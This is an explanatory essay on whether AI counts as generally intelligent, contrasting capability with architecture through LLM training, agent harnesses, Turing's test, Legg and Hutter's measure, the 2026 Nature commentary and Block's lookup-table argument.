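# Capability and architecture in judging whether AI is generally intelligent

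## What do capability, architecture and generality mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI with roughly human breadth of ability. People who argue over whether a system has reached it are often answering different questions. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute separated the question of what an AI can do from the question of which algorithms created it, how they work and where its abilities come from.

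The two men's disagreement was partly about this distinction. Shapira, a software engineer, had been handing his programming to Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, and judged from its work that current AI was on course to surpass the human brain. Byrnes accepted the reports of what coding agents could do but expected lasting limits because of how developers train the models inside them. A list of finished tasks does not show how a system finished them, and a description of the process is not enough to determine which tasks it can finish.

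### The parts of an AI agent

Most current AI agents run on large language models (LLMs), networks that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful example because it publishes both a model and the software that surrounds one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the model, which takes in text and images and produces text. The software is called DeepSeek Harness, and DeepSeek has released its source code. An agent that combines the two has the following parts.

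| Term | Meaning | In the example agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do, judged by its results on tasks under stated conditions | Scores on coding, office and science tasks |
| Architecture | How a system is built to compute | A 40-layer mixture-of-experts Transformer |
| Learning algorithm | The procedure that changes a system in response to data or experience | Next-token prediction, then fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation |
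| Paradigm | An architecture together with its learning algorithm and source of training signal | A Transformer that learns first from existing text and images, then from scored attempts at tasks |
| Harness | The software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act | DeepSeek Harness |

A Transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it updates its representation of a token with information from earlier tokens, an operation called attention. In a "mixture of experts" network, each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses about 16 billion of them for each token it generates.

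A new version number may not show which of these parts changed. Between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek changed the architecture, mainly to reduce the memory needed for long texts. It also nearly doubled the size of the network, increased the training data from 32 trillion to 45 trillion tokens and built new practice tasks. It kept the later stages of the learning algorithm the same, writing that this part of the work "introduces no algorithmic innovation". The newer model performs better overall, but because so much changed at once, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the architecture.

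The definition of capability includes "stated conditions" for a similar reason. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash at several levels of reasoning effort and in several harnesses. It reports that the model matches the leading closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, but still trails them on the science-heavy Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### How developers make a language model

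Training starts from a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the true next token. This is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training program shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process on more text. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on 33 trillion tokens. Byrnes compares the data used to train such a model to tens of thousands of human lifetimes.

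The resulting network can continue text, but it needs post-training to become an assistant that reliably does a job. For V4, DeepSeek first made separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each went through supervised fine-tuning, which is also next-token prediction, but on chosen examples of good answers.

Reinforcement learning came next. The model makes several attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A simple rule can score answers that are checkable, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests. For other tasks, DeepSeek had the model itself grade attempts against a rubric, and trained its grading too. The company then merged the specialist models into one by distillation. The single model generates its own text, and training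 moves its token probabilities towards those the specialists would have assigned.

The source of the training signal therefore shifts from text that people wrote to scores on the model's own attempts. Researchers who know this whole recipe can still disagree about where the finished model's ability comes from. Byrnes thinks most of it comes from imitating human text. He cites a finding that a model without reinforcement learning on checkable answers tends to reach, within a thousand tries, the answer that the further-trained model gives on its first. Picking out one success in a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and he puts the contribution of pre-training at hundreds or thousands of bits. The estimate is rough, and Byrnes warns that papers from outside the leading companies may miss those companies' best methods. Bits are also a poor measure of usefulness,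 because ten bits can make an agent dependable when it previously succeeded once in a thousand tries and was worthless for most work.

### How an agent runs

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model generates one token, adds it to the text so far, and generates the next. Much of the output may be chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the answer. V4 has three settings for this, from no written reasoning to a maximum-effort mode.

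Tokens alone change nothing outside the model, so a harness has to turn some of them into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user wants a diagram added to a project's README file:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, details of the working folder and the user's request.
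2. The model generates a tool call, for instance a command that displays the file.
3. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model generates a message to the user and no further tool call.

Memory in this arrangement is mostly text that the harness supplies again at every step. The text must fit in the context window, the most a model can take in at once, which is a million tokens for V4.1-Flash. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which Bolin calls compaction. A model can also learn a task from instructions or examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Continual learning is more demanding, since it means lasting, open-ended learning from experience after initial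 training. Byrnes doubts that a context window can provide it.

A model and its harness can be separated. Codex can send its prompts to other compatible models, and DeepSeek's harness works with a long list of providers, as i-SCOOP reported when the harness was released. An agent's results can therefore improve without any change to the model. They can also depend on safeguards. Anthropic offers one underlying model both as Claude Mythos 5 and, with extra filters, as Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, a request that sets off one of Fable's filters goes to an older Claude model, so someone testing Fable on advanced biology there may be grading the older model.

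### Where the term AGI came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland is the first person known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about future arms races. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud was mainly interested in what these systems could replace. He left their architecture open, saying that they might copy the brain's design but did not have to.

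The phrase caught on through a different source, a book on broadly capable AI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. They thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the researcher Shane Legg suggested the new name. It contrasted with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers felt their field had lost sight of broadly capable machines in favour of projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone else's research, and points out that the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field.

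Goertzel avoided the older phrase "strong AI" because John Searle had used it in philosophy for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Consciousness is a separate question from the two Byrnes raises. Gubrud said explicitly that his systems need not be conscious, and *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) likewise distinguishes a conscious machine from one with human-level performance across tasks. Evidence that a system can do most human jobs would not establish that it has experiences, nor would doubts about its experiences count against its ability to do the jobs.

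### Two senses of generality

Generality means breadth, but writers use the word for the breadth of two different things. Some mean the range of skills a system has now. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), the writer Robin Sloan declared that generality had arrived, because every landmark AI before language models had served one purpose, such as playing Go (AlphaGo) or predicting the shapes of proteins (AlphaFold). The AGI framework from Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues also scores breadth, across ten cognitive domains, according to Fortune (2026).

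Other authors focus on the ability to learn new skills. Bergmann and Downie give the example of a multimodal model that can handle text, images and speech but cannot go on to learn to drive a car. They also quote the AI researcher Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Gubrud's phrase "acquire, manipulate and reason with" requires both kinds of breadth, which may be why later readers could interpret the term either way.

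In *Winter Garden*, Sloan dismisses such distinctions with a rule he calls Robin's Razor, which says that anyone who finds themselves "parsing different flavors of generality" is already looking at AGI. The rule is defensible as advice on when to start using the term, but having many skills is still different from being able to acquire new ones. A newborn child has almost no skills and can acquire an enormous range of them, while a program with ten thousand skills and fixed weights might acquire very few. LLMs fall somewhere between these cases because in-context learning lets them take up some unfamiliar tasks from a prompt alone. Experiments are needed to determine how far this ability extends.

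The psychologist Alison Gopnik raises a more basic objection. She told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these can conflict, as when young children learn flexibly but plan badly. This counts against any definition that requires a general system to be good at everything, but not against calling some systems more general than others. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, and holds only that some are more general than others. Generality here means the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn to do, including tasks nobody prepared it for.

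### Differences in degree and in kind

A difference in degree is one that more of the same resource, such as compute or data, could close. For example, V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger budget of thinking tokens. It still does worse on tests of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller number of parameters, so a bigger network would be the obvious remedy there. A claim that a difference is one of degree therefore has to name the resource that would close it.

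A difference in kind is a gap that no practical amount of the same resource would close. For example, one system for multiplying numbers is a table of the 100 products of pairs of digits from 0 to 9. Another is the long multiplication taught in schools, which uses the same 100 products along with rules for carrying, shifting and adding.

The table and the procedure both score 100% on single-digit multiplication, and more questions of that type would not tell them apart. The table has no entry for 37 × 46, but the procedure works out 37 × 6 = 222 and 37 × 40 = 1,480, and adds them to get 1,702.

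Enlarging the table to cover all numbers up to 99 takes only 10,000 entries, so if the task stops at two digits, the two systems differ in degree. But a table for numbers of up to *n* digits needs 10²ⁿ entries. At twenty digits that is 10⁴⁰, far more than anything could store, while long multiplication needs only 400 single-digit products and some addition, so over that range the systems differ in kind. Whether two systems differ in degree or in kind can therefore depend on the range of tasks, and anyone who claims either should say which range they mean.

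The long-multiplication example covers skill but not learning, since the procedure will never learn division however many multiplications it does. Also, not every change of architecture creates a difference in kind. For example, V4.1-Flash stores its record of a long text in about a quarter of the memory that V4-Flash needs, but more memory chips would make up that difference.

Steady improvement does not rule out a difference in kind. Byrnes used to predict that LLMs would plateau, but he stopped using the word because it implies no progress along any axis. He noted that chess engines, for example, are still getting better at chess.

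## Is behaviour enough to decide whether a system is generally intelligent?

Many AI researchers hold that a system is generally intelligent if it does well enough over a wide enough range of tasks, whatever goes on inside it. They accept that, judged this way, looking up products in a table is equal to doing long multiplication until the numbers are too long for the table. Critics reply that some ways of producing right answers involve no intelligence at all.

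### Turing's test

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the best-known case for judging machines by their performance in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to argue about, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing also considered the objection that only the machine itself could know whether it thinks. He replied that the same is true of other people, and that we get by with the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

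A machine might also think in a way so unlike a person's that it loses the game. Turing called this a very strong objection, in a passage quoted in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), but said it need not trouble us if some machine can play the game well. On this view, passing is enough to show that a machine thinks, but failing doesn't show that it can't. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that Turing asked about thinking and hardly used the word "intelligence" after his title. Later writers took the game as a test of general intelligence because a conversation can turn to any subject.

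The game relies on a human judge, and Block argues that judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and replying with a stock question about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. More recently, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5, a large language model from OpenAI, for the human 73% of the time. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, notes that this is much more often than they picked the actual humans. A machine that judges pick more often than real people has probably learned something about what judges look for, as well as how to converse.

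### A formula for performance

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a measure of intelligence that needs no judge. Shane Legg had earlier suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of ideal learning agents. They collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence, took the common core to be an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that as an equation.

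In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and gets a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, which is the best that anyone can do with fair coins. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward across all such environments, with simple environments counting for more:

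Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
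- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. They compare it to an IQ question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a more complicated polynomial also fits them and gives 58. A specialist such as Deep Blue gets a low score, since chess adds only one term to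 the sum, and that term is small because the rules of chess take many bits to describe.

This formula represents the agent only as a rule from histories to actions. If a neural network and a written list give the same probabilities for the same histories, they get the same score, and Legg and Hutter write that the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". A finite table can come arbitrarily close to the score of any other agent. The weights have a finite sum, so a long enough list of simple environments accounts for nearly all of the weight. Total reward cannot exceed 1, so nearly all of the reward in each of those environments arrives within some finite number of turns. A table that copies the agent's behaviour in those environments for that many turns therefore gets almost the same score.

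Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table, since either could solve a huge range of problems. They treat understanding the same way. If it improves performance in some environment, their intelligence measure, Υ, already measures it, and if it has no measurable effect, they see no practical reason to care about it.

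The equation is hard to use because no program can calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. K also depends on the computer that runs the programs. Switching computers changes K by only a limited number of bits, but a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Fixing these problems would change which agents score best, but the score would still depend only on what the agents do.

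### Levels of AGI

Legg later worked with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind on *Levels of AGI* (2023), a scheme that people could apply to real products. Its first principle is that a definition should focus on capabilities, not processes. They reasoned that a system could reach AGI without thinking as people do, and that there is no agreed scientific test for a quality such as consciousness.

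"Levels of AGI" grades AI systems by comparing their performance with that of skilled adults. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each grade can apply to narrow or general systems. The paper rates AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging general AI. To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

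In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for giving generality only two values, although generality comes in degrees. A model that excels at mathematics and programming but is poor at everything else is broader than AlphaFold and narrower than an office worker, but the scheme has no column for such intermediate cases.

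Rating systems on a single scale of performance has a similar problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike those familiar from people. An overall grade for such a system depends heavily on which tasks the grader picks. Both criticisms are reasons to record performance in more detail, and neither requires examining the system's mechanism.

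### The 2026 argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) applied this way of judging to current language models in a February commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and concluded that by reasonable standards the answer is yes. The four authors are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy.

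They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They then require breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They give no exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. People are clear examples of general intelligence, while a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however good it is at arithmetic.

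Much of the argument consists of removing requirements that no individual person meets. On Johnson's account, the authors hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or abilities beyond the human range. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

1. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier covers gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
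3. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. They do not require the third, because hardly anyone reaches it and people still count as generally intelligent.

| Objection | Reply from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Language models state falsehoods with confidence | People also have false memories, biases and illusions |
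| They have no body | An alien who communicated only by radio would seem intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis took nothing from his intelligence |
| They set no goals of their own | An oracle that gave accurate answers, but only when asked, would still be intelligent |
| They need far more data than a child does | A chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took a year |
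| They have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed |
| They know only words | Language is humanity's most powerful tool for capturing knowledge about reality |
| They are not yet reliable or profitable enough | Speed, efficiency and profit may result from intelligence but do not define it |

Chen and colleagues also address the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it and so must fail on truly new problems. The claim that they must fail is a prediction about performance, so researchers can test it by giving models new problems, without examining their internal workings.

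Philosophers who commented at Daily Nous found several of the replies too quick. Will Conner argued that the case for a body rests on a generally intelligent system's need to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, which Hawking did all his life, and not on a need for limbs. Daniel Story saw a tension between defining AGI by the tasks that people can do and dismissing as human-centred the complaint that some of those tasks involve movement. The chess comparison also shows less than it seems to. Two players of equal strength are equally good at chess, but one who can learn in a year what takes the other ten has an advantage when they take up a new game. By some definitions, such as the AI researcher François Chollet's, that advantage is intelligence.

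Chen and colleagues argue for judging machines as people judge each other, without examining the mechanism. People infer that others understand from their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving. No single test is decisive, but the evidence builds up. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded, so anyone who insists on fully understanding the mechanism first may wait a long time for a verdict.

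The opening definition equates intelligence with the ability to do the tasks, so under it a long enough list of results settles the question. But if people infer intelligence from results, the results are evidence of something beyond that ability, and the inference could be wrong. The commentary uses both ideas, and its critics mostly attack the first.

### Replies to the commentary

The writer and AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio responded within a week. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026), he argues that the authors' reasoning is circular. He says that engineers build language models to produce text that looks like the product of thought, so such text cannot be evidence that the models think. When a model passes the bar exam, he would say only that it "behaves as if it knows the law".

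The circularity is a serious problem for Turing's game, where success depends on a judge's impression and a developer can train a system to make that impression. It is much less serious when the result does not depend on an impression. A program either runs or does not, and Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. He thinks many uses of language are different because their point is to convey something the speaker has. For instance, a model can produce consoling words, but in his view it cannot provide a companion's presence. He may be right about consolation, but his doubt is about experience and company more than the breadth of a system's abilities.

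Salvaggio blames the commentary's conclusion on functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Philosophers usually call that view behaviourism. Functionalism, as Block explains it, defines a mental state by its causal role, including its effects on other inner states. A functionalist, unlike a behaviourist, therefore has a reason to look inside the machine.

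In a second reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draw on a lesson from psychology, that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and could do so with photographs they had never seen. Few people would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

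Their modern example compares how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same final rating. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a firm verdict even when the prompt mentioned the uncertainty. The researchers conclude that the matching ratings had hidden a difference in how people and models judge. But they found that difference by examining more behaviour, including the responses to uncertain cases and the reasons given. The experiment therefore supports wider testing more strongly than it supports the claim that behaviour cannot reveal process.

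Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse the commentary of loosening an older, stricter idea of AGI, which they attribute partly to Legg and Hutter. Legg and Hutter required success across a far wider range of environments than any set of exams covers. They also ruled out any appeal to mechanism, so their definition supports the complaint about breadth but not the one about process. Other shortcomings on the list, such as trouble with long tasks, concern performance at the start of 2026, and a later model could overcome them without a change in how language models work.

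*Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of abilities, and objects more to the commentary's question than to its argument. If that description is right, there may be no single process behind general intelligence in people, and the most anyone could ask for would be a record of which abilities a system has.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's paper, published 45 years before the Nature commentary, contains the most influential argument against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to everything anyone might ever say to them, yet only one of them might be intelligent.

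To give his opponents every advantage, Block first improves on Turing's test. He drops the human judge and supposes that there is some fair definition of a "sensible" reply. He also replaces actual success with a capacity to succeed, so that a paralysed person, or someone who chooses to act stupid, still counts as intelligent. This gives what he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, on which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Then he describes a machine that has the capacity and, he says, no intelligence:

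1. Programmers consider every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite.
2. They keep each conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. For consistency, they might write that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. The interrogator types a remark, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second line, B.
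4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, and prints the fourth line of one of them. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Block imagines a machine that replies sensibly to whatever anyone types. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every joke and argument in advance. Block then extends the idea from conversation to behaviour in general. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send grids of black and white dots to the brain. Only a finite number of grid sequences can occur in a given time, so a robot could in principle store a response to each.

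Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until someone learns his method. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than programmers, had produced its tape. It is unintelligent because all it does is search the list on that tape, and the list's human origin only explains why people find the output impressive. Learning from human text is therefore not enough to put a language model in the same class as Block's machine. A critic would have to show that what the model does with its training is comparably simple.

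Block does not require a machine to work like a brain. He imagines meeting Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His psychologism rules out some processes without requiring any particular one. Chen and colleagues agree that intelligence need not follow a human design. Block admits that he cannot say exactly what his machine lacks. He calls the missing quality "richness" of information processing and suggests that it has to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving.

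One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. Legg and Hutter say that if the machine does lack intelligence, that doesn't matter. A more common answer is that no such machine could exist.

### How large the machine would be

Suppose speakers use a vocabulary of 10,000 (10⁴) words and a whole exchange lasts only 100 words. There are then (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if the machine stored one string on every atom, it would need 10³²⁰ universes.

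Most of those strings are gibberish, so Block used a lower count. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour of conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. Block also suggested storing the strings as a branching tree. The machine then needs only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's half of the conversation adds branches, and the count falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰. His other suggestion was to limit the conversation to Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. In the 100-word exchange, with half the words coming from the interrogator, the two changes together leave 850⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁴⁶) branches, which is still far more than the number of atoms.

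The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson centred his reply on these numbers in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Complexity theory studies how the time and memory a task needs grow with its size. The look-up machine shows that a program could in principle pass a Turing test of any fixed length. For Aaronson, the interesting question is whether a program can pass with resources that grow manageably as the conversation gets longer. The table cannot, because every further word from the interrogator multiplies its size by 10,000, whereas a person can keep talking for another hour with the same brain. Over conversations of any length, the table and the talker therefore differ in kind, as the table of products and long multiplication do for large numbers.

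The same arithmetic shows that language models are not look-up tables of this sort. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible three-word messages. Even if each parameter held a complete reply, the model would not have one for every message. On Block's more generous count, it could not cover every sensible opening sentence of 20 words. The model has to work out its replies by some procedure that serves many different inputs. This rules out the one process that Block showed to be too poor to count as intelligent, but it does not establish that the model's procedure is rich enough.

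One reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) complained that language models have access to memory, data and energy that no person has, and suggested comparing them with people on equal energy and space. The reader likened comparing them without such limits to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing the achievement of flight. Equal limits would lower the models' standing considerably. They would also change the question from what a system can do to how efficiently it does it, which Chen and colleagues regard as a separate matter.

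### What behaviour is evidence of

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a possible system could meet it while plainly lacking intelligence, even if the universe has no room for that system. He added that the tapes might fit inside a head if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, although this does not show that anyone could build the machine.

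The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block a revised definition, similar to the later complexity argument. Intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block replied that this gives up the original position, because a rule about the method is a rule about inner processing, which concedes that behaviour alone is not enough. He also doubted that the revision would work. Human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful, and a strict rule would then exclude people. A machine that calculated the path of every particle in someone's body would behave as that person does without any such explosion, and Block was inclined to call it unintelligent too. This example is much less persuasive than the table, as he half admits by calling his case for it incomplete.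 The simulation would contain a working copy of everything the brain does, so it could hardly lack richness.

If Block's machine is unintelligent, intelligent behaviour cannot be the definition of intelligence. It is still a good sign of intelligence, and the size argument strengthens the case for treating it as one. A real system has limited memory, so the longer and more varied its success with unfamiliar material, the less likely it is that someone stored the answers in advance.

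Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, used this distinction to criticise the Nature commentary on Daily Nous. He argues that people infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, and that this inference should take account of everything known about the case. A shopper can normally identify fruit at a glance, but not if they know that skilled people have spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, he argues, knowing that someone is a person with an ordinary brain and no phone is a good reason to take their answers at face value, and nobody has that reason with a language model.

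Maudlin is right that the background matters, but he also says that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The look-up table was judged unintelligent because its process is trivial, and a language model uses a different process, so the table cannot support that assumption.

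We judge whether people understand something without examining their brains, partly because we could learn little about it that way, but researchers can record and alter every number inside a model. Another commenter at Leiter Reports pointed to "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. They help a model continue a pattern that it has encountered only in the prompt, which is hard to describe as retrieving a stored answer. The same commenter listed evidence for and against the view that models represent the world systematically. Such evidence can confirm or weaken an inference from behaviour, so someone who regards behaviour as only a sign of intelligence has good reason to use it.

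### Five things a definition of AI can be about

People who disagree about Block's machine may be trying to define different things. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) says a working definition should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. Wang also sorts existing definitions by the aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce. SciPod, a research-summary site, describes these types of definition as different perspectives with different research goals.

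| Type | What the machine should share with people | How it would treat Block's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The structure of the brain | Unintelligent, since a tape and a search are nothing like a brain |
| Behaviour | Outward behaviour | Intelligent, for as long as the table lasts |
| Capability | The ability to solve problems that matter to people | Intelligent over the range that the table covers |
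| Function | Cognitive functions such as reasoning, learning and planning | Unintelligent, since it only searches |
| Principle | The basic principle that makes human thinking intelligent | Depends on the principle |

The verdicts in the last column follow from the definitions and are not Wang's own. Turing's game fits the behaviour definition, while *Levels of AGI* and the Nature commentary mostly fit the capability one. Legg and Hutter's measure scores capability, although the ideal agent in Hutter's theory is derived from a single principle, which is to maximise reward while favouring simple explanations. Salvaggio's view is closer to function, since he describes intelligence as an inner state that makes it possible to weigh evidence and resolve doubt.

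Wang himself defines intelligence by principle. His definition requires a system to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that it does not know enough and lacks the time and memory to consider everything. Block's machine does not qualify because it never adapts, has the answer to every remark before the conversation begins, and has all the storage it could need. Aaronson used limits on storage to show that the machine could not exist, while Wang makes such limits part of his definition of intelligence.

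A definition based on adaptation can explain why a lookup table is unintelligent without requiring intelligent systems to have brains. Adaptation is hard to measure, though, because test scores show only whether a system solved a problem, not whether it adapted to do so. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because people judge animals and human experts by what they achieve.

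## Why do some authors read a difference between architectures as a difference in degree?

Researchers who compare AI designs by their results often ask how much more computing power the weaker design would need to match the stronger one. If it would need ten times as much, they say the stronger design has a compute multiplier of 10. This expresses a difference in how two systems work as an amount of computing power, and it is the main reason forecasts so often treat a new architecture as a difference in degree.

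### Compute multipliers

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2025 passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rates innovations by a multiplier. An innovation with a multiplier of 2 lets a company reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. He included both changes to the architecture and more efficient ways of running a model on its chips among these innovations.

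Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that effective compute is a developer's actual training compute multiplied by its gain in efficiency. A developer with three times as much compute as last year, and methods four times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. This measure puts chips, algorithms and better data on one scale.

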